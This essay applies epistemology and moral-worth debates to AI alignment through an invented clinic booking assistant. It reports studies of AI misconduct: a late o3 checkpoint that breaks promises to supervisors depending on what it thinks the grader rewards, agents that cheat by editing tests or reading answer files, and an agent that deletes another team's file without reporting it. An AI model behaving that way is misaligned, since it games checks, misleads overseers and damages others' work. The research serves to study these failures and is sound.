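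A single implanted belief proved ambiguous. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain style of code and adopts that style, it may be pleasing the grader, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. The researchers therefore gave the grader and a rival authority opposite preferences, and trained a second copy of the model with the preferences reversed. For a feature *f*, a grader G and a rival D, the measure is

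gap = R(G prefers *f*, D prefers not-*f*) − R(G prefers not-*f*, D prefers *f*)

where R is the share of outputs with the feature. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative one that it sides with the rival. When averaging over tasks, the researchers compared log-odds instead of percentages, because a feature that is already very common or very rare has little room to move.

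They applied this to four checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from a reinforcement learning run meant to make OpenAI's o3 more capable. None had received safety training. The features were coding style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. The four authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. Covering three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions required 36 separately trained copies of each checkpoint.

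Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in favor of the grader grew during training, while the gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to authority in general. The increase in the grader's gap was clear on short Python problems but smaller and less certain on some longer tasks.

The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, though it can't finish its task without that tool. They measured how often it broke the promise, over about 300 runs per condition:

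| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint usually kept its promises when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and usually broke them when it believed the opposite. In a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, the gap between the two conditions was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

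This is strong evidence that the late checkpoint's honesty depended on the grader. But a small gap would not have shown that a model was honest, because a model that always broke its promises would have a gap of zero, just like one that always kept them. A model devoted to OpenAI's leadership would have a negative gap, because it would break its promise whenever it believed the leadership preferred a finished task.

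The measure works only if the implanted documents change the model's beliefs and nothing else. A proper test of sensitivity would hold the policy fixed, but this method changes the parameters, so each copy is strictly a new model. Højmark and colleagues did not compare the original and retrained models broadly on unrelated tasks. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because so much text about honesty made the model more honest.

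To check the method against known answers, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. On short Python problems, the gaps favored the right authority every time. But on the other three tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader, which the researchers attribute to weak training and the original model's leanings. They also tested models that Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until the models learned to cheat by editing the tests. For one style feature, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

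The evidence that reward-seeking grows over training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. Differences in how convincing the documents were could have favored one authority over another, but those differences can't easily explain why the same documents had a larger effect later in training. A null result on a new model would be hard to interpret, since the documents might have failed to change the model's beliefs, and a more capable model might detect that somebody had altered them.

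### Tracking as a condition of human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) had earlier brought Nozick's condition explicitly into the ethics of AI in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They wanted to make precise the demand, made in the debate on autonomous weapons, that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force. They argue that a person's presence is not enough, because someone who merely presses a button when a light goes on controls very little.

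Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven begin with John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, a person controls an action if the process that produced it is their own and responds to reasons. A man with severe agoraphobia may see a strong reason to go outside and help somebody, but his fear would keep him indoors, so he lacks this control. They then redefine responsiveness to reasons in terms of Nozick's "tracking", listing his four conditions and using a Gettier case to explain them.

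The resulting tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant facts in its surroundings and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. These two requirements correspond closely to the two kinds of sensitivity above. A separate tracing condition requires at least one person involved to be able to understand both what the system can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

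Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's requirement concerning facts is stronger than Nozick's, because they require correct answers in a great variety of possible worlds. They discuss an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, since most of the wolf photographs contained snow. If a particular wolf had been a husky, its photograph would probably have had no snow, and the classifier would have given the right answer. Like the letter-sorter, it passes the test in the nearest world, but it fails when the test covers a variety of worlds, with snow and with green vegetation. The letter-sorter also fails this stronger requirement once those worlds include the fixed-length form.

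They let people meet the condition by changing the system's surroundings instead of the system. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists could use a separate lane. A clinic that knew how its assistant worked could require doctors to write longer letters about urgent patients. The assistant would still have a proxy goal, but its overlap with the intended goal would no longer be a coincidence.

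A system can track somebody's reasons and still behave badly. Suppose a commander carries out an unlawful attack by deliberately using a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the weapon satisfies the tracking condition because it responds to the commander's bad reasons. They consider this an advantage, since the commander is clearly to blame.

### A system that would refuse

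Suppose the assistant would refuse to make patients from an ethnic minority wait longest if the clinic's owners came to want this. It fails the test for intentions, which it could pass only by carrying out the policy, but it responds correctly to what is right.

Veluwenkamp (2022) identifies a related ambiguity in the tracking condition, which could refer to motivating or normative reasons. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favor of acting. Alida takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain, but if it is going to stay dry, she has no normative reason to take it. Other writers on human control had mostly interpreted tracking as following people's motives and plans. Veluwenkamp argues that it must mean following normative reasons, because the theories of responsibility it is based on are about normative reasons. A drug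 addict who can't stop acts on motives, but she lacks control because she can't respond to the good reasons for stopping.

On this interpretation the refusing assistant passes, since there is no good reason for the owners' policy. But it becomes harder to say whose control the assistant is under. If good reasons are the same for everybody, as many utilitarians believe, tracking them doesn't connect the system to any particular person. Veluwenkamp prefers to let the tracing condition alone determine who is responsible.

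Nozick's own test might not reveal the conflict. For a decent clinic, the nearest worlds in which its wishes differ are those where it makes a change like the switch to waiting time, and an assistant could follow every such change while refusing to discriminate. The conflict arises only if we require the assistant to follow its owners' wishes however much they change.

The present owners might also want the assistant to refuse them if they ever became corrupt. By refusing, it would then follow their current wishes over their later ones. However, owners who are equally sure that urgency is the only fair standard could also tell it to resist a harmless switch to waiting time.

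The assistant could also be wrong about what is right. Suppose the clinic gives later appointments to patients who need an interpreter, because the interpreter works only in the afternoon. This could look like discrimination in the booking records, and the assistant might refuse to follow a policy that helps the patients it means to protect. If it refuses openly, the owners can explain the policy or make the bookings themselves. If it pretends to comply but sorts patients in its own way, the owners may not find out that it has misunderstood the policy.

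## Reliability: good behavior from a dependable process

Whether a success is modally safe or sensitive depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. The reliability condition instead concerns how often the process behind the success succeeds. Reliability seems easier to check, since a clinic can count how many patients its booking assistant places correctly.

### Goldman's process reliabilism

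Alvin Goldman, who also published the fake-barn case, argued in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. He contrasted processes that often produce false beliefs, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization, with processes that mostly produce true ones, such as seeing, remembering and careful reasoning. Goldman didn't specify exactly what share of the beliefs must be true, but it can be less than 100%, so a justified belief can still be false.

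Reasoning needs separate treatment, because even perfect reasoning can lead from false premises to a false conclusion. Goldman calls a process that works on other beliefs conditionally reliable if it mostly produces true beliefs when it starts from true ones. His theory then has two main clauses:

- If a process that doesn't rely on other beliefs produces a belief, the belief is justified if the process is reliable.
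- If a process that does rely on other beliefs produces it, the belief is justified if the process is conditionally reliable and those other beliefs are justified too.

Goldman's theory is a theory of justification, so it doesn't remove Gettier cases. Reading clocks is a reliable way to tell the time, so on this theory the person looking at Russell's stopped clock has a justified belief that happens to be true.

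### Reliable policies and reliable training

Two different processes lie behind an AI system's good behavior, so the reliability condition has two alignment versions:

- **Policy reliability:** the trained policy behaves well in a high share of cases.
- **Training reliability:** the training process yields well-behaved policies in a high share of runs.

A system can have a reliable policy without coming from a reliable training process, and the reverse is also possible. Of the ten booking assistants that developers trained on the same records, nine sorted by letter length and one by urgency. If good behavior includes placing patients well at clinics with the fixed-length form, training succeeded in only one run out of ten, yet the assistant from that run has a very reliable policy. Conversely, a method that produces urgency-sorters in 99 runs out of 100 is excellent, but a clinic that bought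 the assistant from the remaining run still has one that doesn't sort by urgency.

Training reliability gives developers a reason to expect good behavior before they test a system. But as with luck, the method matters for training the next system, while judging an existing one depends on its policy. Policy reliability is therefore the better candidate for a condition of alignment.

Goldman's idea of conditional reliability can distinguish between assistants with the same plain success rate. An urgency-sorter that receives exaggerated grades is still conditionally reliable. The letter-sorter at a clinic with the form is not, because it gets half the placements wrong even though it measures every letter correctly.

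Measuring training reliability takes many training runs, and a company that trains a large model once has a sample of one. Researchers can train small systems many times. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 training pipelines, in which agents learned one or more tasks in sequence, and tested the agents in more than 250 environments unlike those they had trained in. They found that salient features play a driving role in how goals generalise. If something similar holds for the clinic's assistants, and letter length is easier to pick up than urgency, then training more of them would not help, because most runs would produce the same mistake.

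### The generality problem

The generality problem, which also arises for modal safety, is the best-known difficulty for Goldman's theory. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman set it out in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). In their example, Smith looks out of his window and believes that there is a maple tree nearby. Only a type of process has a success rate, and the single event that led to Smith's belief belongs to many types. These include seeing, seeing through a window, and identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and each may have a different success rate.

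Conee and Feldman ask for a rule that picks out the right type of process. It must be principled, give sensible verdicts about which beliefs are justified, and stay true to the spirit of reliabilism. They argue that nobody has found one. In the stopped clock case, how reliable the process is depends heavily on which type we choose. Reading a clock gives the right time in nearly all cases. Reading this particular clock gives the right time, to the minute, for two of the 1,440 minutes in a day, or about 0.14%. Reading it at a moment when it happens to be right succeeds every time.

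The letter-sorter's reliability varies in the same way with the cases that an evaluator counts:

| Cases counted | Correct placements |
|---|---|
| The assistant's own clinic | 99% |
| Clinics that use the form | 50% |
| All clinics, if one in five uses the form | 89.2% |
| The same, if clinics with the form have five times as many patients | 71.8% |
| Only referrals where length and urgency disagree | 0% |

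The 89.2% is a weighted average, 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 50%, and assumes that all the clinics are the same size.

The assistant's parameters and standing instructions determine which policy is being assessed, but not the range of cases to assess it on. An engineer could therefore read every parameter without learning whether the assistant's reliability is 99%, 50% or 89.2%.

James Beebe proposed a statistical answer in 2004, which is to keep dividing the cases by any factor that affects the success rate until no further division makes a difference. The form clearly affects the assistant's success, so this rules out the 89.2% and leaves separate figures of 99% and 50%. But whether a letter's length matches the patient's urgency also affects success, and dividing the cases by that gives one group with a 100% success rate and another with 0%. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson raised the general objection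 that if we can always find another relevant factor, Beebe's proposal makes every process either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable.

Stefan Buijsman's *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* (2022) discusses people who rely on AI systems. Such a system may be very reliable on the inputs it normally receives but very unreliable on most of the inputs it could receive. Buijsman argues that classifying the process more finely doesn't solve this problem. He proposes measuring reliability only over inputs similar to the actual one, and over beliefs with similar content. By this measure, the assistant is reliable when it reads an ordinary letter and unreliable when it reads a form, which seems right. But the proposal helps only someone who knows which similarities matter, and to a doctor, a letter and a form about the same patient may look like much the same input.

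Mark Heller answers that the context of the conversation selects the relevant type. This works well for practical decisions. The manager of the assistant's own clinic needs the 99%, and a company that wants to sell the assistant to every clinic in the country needs the 89.2% or the 71.8%. But the assistant's goal is the same whoever is asking, so on a motivational definition, a figure that changes with who is asking can't determine whether the assistant is aligned.

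### How often agents cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a current measure of policy reliability. One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in how its work is checked, or takes another illegitimate shortcut, instead of doing the task properly. The tracker reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

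Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a file store that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

These are some of the results, including four that come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker:

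| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be noise. Someone choosing an agent for work like Gray Swan's scenarios has good reason to prefer GPT-6.2 Astra to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan also keeps the test items private, so developers are unlikely to have trained their models on them.

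GPT-6.2 Astra's 99.2% rate of good behavior is an average over 25 scenarios that Gray Swan put together, each given the same weight. The rate may differ in a user's own work, which might contain many more situations like the shared file store, or none. The average also doesn't show how the cheating is spread across scenarios. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 has a cheating rate of 4%, and so does a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. A user could avoid the first model's cheating by not giving it one kind of task, but that wouldn't work for the second model.

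The company an agent keeps can matter more than which model it is. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in* AI agent swarms, ran 17 experiments on about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If we take those two rates as fixed and a share *p* of agents has a cheating neighbor, the overall percentage that cheats is

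2 + 42*p*

That comes to about 6% if one agent in ten has such a neighbor, and 23% if half of them do. This is an instance of the generality problem, though Vaid doesn't mention it, because the models have no single rate of cheating even when their parameters stay the same.

Instructions also affect how often models cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts. Under the baseline prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some had searched the internet for published solutions, and others had read the answers from the testing system's files. The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, though prompting against cheating increased it in four models.

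The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, comes from a comment on Gray Swan's results. Some evidence supports that inference. InternetUA mentions research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. The reverse inference, from little cheating to a good goal, is much weaker. For example, Højmark and colleagues' late checkpoint of o3 would have looked fairly honest to anyone who tested it only while it believed that its grader rewarded honesty.

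### Reliable by accident

Even if we could agree on which cases to count, reliability might not be enough. Keith Lehrer's *Theory of Knowledge* (1990) contains the standard counterexample. A surgeon secretly implants a device in Mr. Truetemp's head. It measures the temperature very accurately and causes him to have accurate thoughts about it. Truetemp accepts these thoughts and never checks a thermometer. He now thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer says that Truetemp doesn't know this, although his belief comes from an extremely reliable process.

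The intuition is not entirely stable. Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg reported in 2008 that students were more willing to say that a man like Truetemp knows the temperature after reading about someone who clearly lacked knowledge, and less willing after reading about someone who clearly had it.

Lehrer argues that Truetemp lacks knowledge because he has no idea whether his thoughts about the temperature are trustworthy. This explanation doesn't carry over well to AI, since nobody expects the clinic's assistant to have evidence that its goal is good. Another explanation is that his reliability has the wrong source. In some versions of the story, a falling rock rather than a surgeon rewires his brain so that he is always right about the temperature, which makes his reliability a pure accident.

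Alvin Plantinga's theory in *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993) excludes such accidents. It says that a true belief is knowledge only if it comes from faculties that are working properly, in the kind of environment they suit, according to a design plan that aims at truth and is good at achieving it. The plan need not have a conscious designer. The man whose brain was rewired by a rock doesn't know the temperature, because his brain isn't working according to any plan. Lehrer's own version is harder for Plantinga, because the surgeon did design the device to be accurate.

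Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) explains how a trait can have a function without a designer. On her account, a trait's function is roughly the effect that explains why earlier copies of it survived and spread. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, so pumping is their function. A trait can have a function it seldom performs, as with sperm, whose function is to fertilize eggs even though almost none of them do.

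Training is a kind of selection, so we can ask what it selected an AI system's policy for. But treating proper function as a condition of alignment has an odd result. Suppose a corrupted file leaves a clinic's assistant with exactly the goal the clinic wanted. Nothing selected that goal, so on Millikan's account it has no function, and the assistant fails the condition. A second assistant with identical parameters could pass if those parameters came from training. The two would treat every patient the same way, and it is hard to see why the clinic should trust one more than the other.

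The letter-sorter also passes the proper-function condition, which is odd because it has a proxy goal. Frogs snap at small dark moving things, which in their ponds are usually flies. Philosophers have long argued about whether this behavior is for catching flies or for catching small dark things. Millikan would say that it is for catching food, because only the food explains why frogs that did it survived. By the same reasoning, the function of sorting by letter length is to get urgent patients onto the fast list, because that is why the rule scored well in training. The assistant performs this function at its own clinic, under the conditions in which training selected it. A proper-function condition therefore rules out policies that are good by an accident of origin, but it doesn't rule out the ordinary kind of lucky alignment.

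### What training selects for

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober illustrated a related distinction with a child's toy. Balls of several sizes fall through layers of holes that get smaller further down, so only the smallest balls reach the bottom. All the smallest balls happen to be green, so the toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies this kind of thinking to reinforcement learning, using an equation that George Price developed for evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in how common a trait is:

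Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄

Here *z* is 1 for outputs that have the trait and 0 for the others, *w* is how strongly training favors each output, and a bar marks an average. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if training favors outputs with the trait more than the others on average.

In an invented example, half of a model's outputs are wordy, and these get an average reward of 0.6, while the others get 0.4. If one round of training favors outputs exactly in proportion to reward, the share of wordy outputs rises by the covariance, 0.05, divided by the average reward, 0.5. That is a rise of 0.1, from 50% to 60%. Wordiness can spread this way even if the reward doesn't measure it. In the paper's toy experiment, the reward depended only on a hidden measure of quality, and the researchers made an unrelated trait correlate with quality to different degrees. The trait became more common when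 the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, though it could not spread if no output showed it. The equation tracked these changes very well.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organizations, presents a broader framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies each pressure that makes a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, so that researchers can test claims they have mostly debated in words. For example, it predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

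To see why in a simplified case, suppose a developer spreads 10,000 training steps evenly over 10 environments. A habit that is rewarded in only one of them gets 1,000 steps of reinforcement. With 1,000 environments, it gets only ten. A habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing it can be reinforced at every step, however many environments there are. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a mathematical toy model, in which reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it was very unlikely at the start, as long as training is varied enough. Plotted against the starting probability on logarithmic scales, the variety needed follows a nearly straight line, so each tenfold drop in that probability multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

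Doing what users want also works across environments, so variety should favor it too. But, as Højmark and colleagues noted, it looks the same as reward-seeking whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. Variety alone therefore gives no reason to expect a model to learn the intended goal. Reward-seeking has an advantage where graders make mistakes. If a model can fool the grader in 2% of environments, a reward-seeker can collect the full reward there and an honest model can't. So a policy may become more reliable over a wider range of training cases while its goal gets worse.

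These are predictions about what training tends to favor, and a given model may turn out differently. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat Højmark and colleagues' experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on one model, but the evidence for the effect also comes mainly from a single training run.

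### Trusting systems that nobody can follow

Philosophers of science already use process reliabilism to explain when people may trust software whose workings they can't follow. A climate simulation goes through far more steps than anyone could check. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that scientists can still be justified in believing its results, if the simulation is reliable. They call this view computational reliabilism, and its central definition is Goldman's with a reliable simulation as the process. They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

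- **Verification and validation:** checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match the world
- **Robustness analysis:** checks on whether different models give the same result
- **History:** the record of earlier successes and failures
- **Expert knowledge:** the judgment of people who know the field

Durán and Karin Jongsma extend the view to medical AI in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). They add that a doctor who is justified in believing a system's output may still not be justified in acting on it, because treatment also raises ethical questions.

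The clinic's letter-sorter would do well on most of these standards. It has an excellent history, and its placements match the doctors' own judgments. Robustness analysis could even mislead developers. If they compared the ten assistants they trained, nine would agree on every referral because all nine sort by letter length. Only an expert who wondered about the letters would be likely to find the problem.

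In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2022), Joshua Hatherley, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard criticize the preference for accurate but opaque systems. They argue that the benefits of such a system depend on how doctors and patients interpret its outputs, so a less accurate system that doctors understand may do more good. In reliabilist terms, the process that matters to a patient includes the doctor, so its success rate may differ from the software's.

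The Truetemp case is also a problem for computational reliabilism. A scientist may trust a reliable simulation without knowing its record, much as Truetemp accepts whatever thoughts about the temperature come into his head. If computational reliabilists reply that she must know the record, her justification no longer depends on reliability alone.

The view also applies to belief in a system's outputs, as distinct from belief about its goal. A nurse at the clinic who sees a patient's name on the fast list and concludes that his case is urgent will be right about 99% of the time. Computational reliabilists can call her belief justified, even though she doesn't know that the assistant is sorting by the length of the letters.

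## Competence and acting for the right reasons

A process can be dependable because of someone other than the person who relies on it. In one of Pritchard's examples, a man named Temp checks the temperature of his room by reading a thermometer on the wall. The thermometer is broken, and its readings fluctuate randomly within a range. But whenever Temp looks at it, a helper hidden in the room adjusts the heating so that the temperature matches the reading. Temp's beliefs about the temperature are therefore always true.

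Temp's beliefs are also modally safe, as long as the helper is dependable. Yet he doesn't seem to know how warm the room is. The helper adjusts the room's temperature to match the thermometer, whereas the device in Mr. Truetemp's head at least responds to the temperature.

Pritchard (2012), in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, argues that our thinking about knowledge rests on two intuitions: a person who knows something isn't right by luck, and she is right through her own cognitive ability. People easily treat these as one, since ability usually protects them from luck. But Temp's protection comes from the helper, while Henry, looking at a real barn among the fakes, uses his eyesight well and could still easily have been wrong. Pritchard concludes that a theory of knowledge needs a separate condition for each intuition. Christoph Kelp has objected that Pritchard's own theory gives the wrong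 verdict on Temp. It isn't obvious how the theory can deny that Temp has knowledge, since reading a dial is an ability too.

The competence condition builds on the second intuition. A success meets this condition if the agent's own ability or concern, rather than help from the surroundings, explains the success.

### A helper at the clinic

Suppose the clinic's receptionist has worked out that the booking assistant sorts patients by the length of their letters. She worries about the patients, so she adds pages to the urgent letters and removes pages from the others before the assistant sees them. The assistant now places every patient correctly, and would still do so if the doctors adopted the fixed-length form. Its good behavior is modally safe while she is there, it changes when the facts about a patient change, and its success rate is 100%, even though the receptionist is the one sorting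 the patients.

She designed her help around the way the assistant works, so it isn't a coincidence like the insurer's rule about extra pages. The good placements are therefore no longer lucky, but on a motivational definition the assistant is no better aligned than before, because its goal hasn't changed. This means competence is more than a stricter way of excluding luck.

For many purposes the clinic can treat the assistant and the receptionist as one system, and that system is competent. A company that screens a model's replies with a second program relies on a similar combination. The difference between the parts matters once they no longer work together, for example if the receptionist retires or another clinic buys the assistant because of its record.

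Pritchard's helper changes the facts to fit the reading, so in a closer analogy, a manager would rewrite the clinic's definition of "urgent" every evening to cover whoever the assistant had booked that day. The assistant would always meet the clinic's standard, but only because the manager kept changing the standard to match its bookings. Something similar could happen without anyone planning it, if people who use an assistant for long enough come to want whatever it tends to give them.

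### Sosa's archer

Sosa, one of the defenders of modal safety, later developed an account of knowledge as success through competence. He evaluates attempts of any kind in three ways, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Explanations*, a review of his book of that name, illustrates with an archer:

- A shot is **accurate** if it hits the target.
- It is **adroit** if it manifests the archer's skill.
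- It is **apt** if it hits the target because of that skill.

Suppose a skilled archer shoots well, but a gust of wind blows the arrow off course and a second gust blows it back, so it hits the target. The shot is accurate and adroit, meaning skillful, but it isn't apt, because it hit the target as a result of the wind. In the 3:16 AM interview *the virtue epistemologist*, Sosa defines an apt attempt as one whose success manifests the agent's relevant competence. A belief is accurate if it is true, and knowledge requires a belief that is true because the believer is competent.

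Kvanvig (2010), in *Sosa's Virtue Epistemology*, discusses the fake-barn case as a difficulty, since Henry's belief appears to be virtuous and true without being knowledge. Sosa responds in *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007) that a shot can be apt even if a gust could easily have spoiled it, and that Henry likewise has knowledge of a basic kind. Aptness and modal safety are thus independent, because Henry's belief is apt but not safe, while Temp's is safe but not apt.

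The two gusts resemble suboptimality alignment, in which a bad objective and a second defect cancel out. The letter-sorter is more like an archer who aims at a red flag planted in front of the target. Her skill explains why she hits the flag, but only the position of the flag explains why she also hits the target.

An archer needs enough light and fairly still air as well as skill, and Sosa allows for this by tying a competence to suitable conditions. A defender of the letter-sorter could therefore say that it is competent at finding urgent patients in clinics where doctors write more about them. This is the generality problem again, and it is better to ask what the assistant is able to do. It can find long letters anywhere, but it has no further ability to find urgent patients, so where urgent patients don't have the longest letters, nothing in the assistant corrects the result.

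Another assistant might want urgent patients seen first and use letter length as evidence of urgency, having noticed that the doctors here write more about urgent patients. Today it would make the same placements as the letter-sorter, but when the form arrived, it would look for another sign of urgency, or ask. This assistant has a limited ability but the right aim, and its success at this clinic is apt because it chose letter length as a sign of urgency. Sosa points out that a hunter, unlike an archer in a competition, also has to judge which shots to take. An assistant with that competence would pass an unclear referral to a doctor.

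### Kant's shopkeeper

Moral philosophers have long asked a similar question about actions. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant imagines a shopkeeper who charges fair prices because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper does the right thing, but his action lacks moral worth, meaning that he deserves no moral credit for it. Kant argues that a motive other than morality will sometimes lead to right actions but will often lead to wrong ones, so its agreement with morality is "only very contingent and precarious".

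In *Moral Worth, Credit, and Non-Accidentality*, Singh thinks it is a mistake to read this as a demand for modal safety. Even if self-interest made the shopkeeper charge fair prices extremely reliably, he would deserve no credit for their fairness. Singh concludes that the connection between a creditable motive and a right action is not modal.

The shopkeeper has a proxy goal, since the most profitable prices in his town are also the fair ones. Højmark and colleagues' late checkpoint of o3 resembled him when it kept its promises because it believed its grader rewarded honesty. The philosophers in this debate are writing about people, and it is doubtful whether software can deserve moral credit, but the comparison relies only on their accounts of when a motive leads to the right action non-accidentally. In the clinic's case, we can treat what it intends as what is right.

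### Which motives make success non-accidental

Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits hold that a right action has moral worth if the agent acts for the reasons that make it right. Someone who saves a child from a fire because the child needs help deserves credit, whether or not she thinks of it as her duty. Their best-known example is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery out of compassion, although he believes that helping him is wrong. *Moral Worth and Knowing How to Respond to Reasons* (Cunningham 2021) quotes Markovits on acting for such reasons: "it is no coincidence that my motive issues in the right action".

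Sliwa (2016), in *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, sets a stronger requirement, that the agent must act from both a concern for doing what is right and knowledge that the action is right. She describes Jean, who gives a friend a lift to an important meeting to spare the friend embarrassment. This is the right thing to do, and Jean does it for the reason that makes it right. But if the only way to prevent the embarrassment had been to kill the friend's ex-boyfriend, her motive would not have stopped her. Sliwa thinks that requiring knowledge solves this problem, because a person who knows that an action is right could not easily have been mistaken about it. Her account thus reintroduces modal safety through the definition of knowledge.

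Singh rejects both views. Anna has to choose between telling a friend a hard truth and sparing the friend's feelings. She cares deeply about truth and not at all about feelings, so she tells the truth, which happens to be right on balance. She acted for a reason that made her action right, but if the friend's feelings had mattered more, she wouldn't have noticed. Singh also denies that caring only about rightness is enough. Simon helps a friend move because he thinks it is right, but he thinks so because he believes that morality consists of benefiting friends and harming enemies. Singh instead requires the agent to act on reasons strong enough to make the action right, and to do so because she takes them to be that strong.

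Cunningham describes a similar case, in which Lucy keeps a promise to take her children to school because she promised. But she implicitly believes that even unimportant work meetings outweigh promises to family, and that she may ignore this rule whenever keeping the promise would also make her happy. Cunningham gives her no credit, arguing that credit requires knowing how to respond to the kind of reason on which one acts. A more generous reader could give her a little credit, since she does care about keeping promises.

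These cases are relevant to systems that serve several aims. Suppose the clinic wants to see patients in order of urgency and to avoid sending frail patients home after dark. An assistant whose only goal is to order patients by urgency will usually do what the clinic wants, just as Anna will often be right to tell the truth. That goal is part of the intended goal rather than a stand-in for it. But the assistant behaves well overall only while urgency happens to outweigh everything else.

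### Isserow on competence and robustness

Isserow (2019), in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, thinks that people in this debate have conflated two demands. Nearly everyone agrees that a creditable action can't be right by accident. Most also agree that what a person would have done in other circumstances doesn't settle whether she deserves credit. If someone dives into dangerous rapids to save her poodle, it would be absurd to withhold praise because she wouldn't have done it for a heavier dog. The two demands conflict if an action avoids being right by accident only when the person would also have done the right thing in a range of other circumstances, as Sliwa's account implies.

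How someone would have acted in other circumstances does sometimes seem to matter. We think less of the rescue if the same woman would have stayed on the bank with nobody watching. According to Isserow, this is because that fact is evidence about her actual motive. It suggests that she wanted applause, and the fault lies in that motive, regardless of what she would have done without an audience.

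The same explanation applies to tests of AI systems. On Isserow's approach, when Shah and colleagues' agent followed the anti-expert, its failure was evidence of a goal it already had, not what made it misaligned. A system could also fail a test for reasons unrelated to its goal, such as a false belief, so an evaluator still has to work out why it failed.

Isserow also holds that a good motive isn't enough. Cara wants to do her duty but has no idea whether it includes giving to famine relief, so she flips a coin to decide. If she gives as a result and giving is right, she has succeeded by accident. Isserow therefore requires the agent both to care, for its own sake, about the action's being right or about what makes it right, and to do the right thing competently, which means having justified beliefs about what she is doing.

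She adds that an agent can be competent under one description of an action but not another. A poor swimmer who struggles to save a drowning child may be competent at doing what is right without being competent at swimming. Similarly, the letter-sorter is competent at putting patients with long letters on the fast list, but not at putting urgent patients there.

Justified belief is a lower standard than knowledge. In another of Isserow's examples, John sees a child drowning and is only slightly more confident that he ought to save her than that he owes it to himself to stay on shore. He jumps in and rescues her. He didn't know that this was right, but it seems harsh to refuse him credit.

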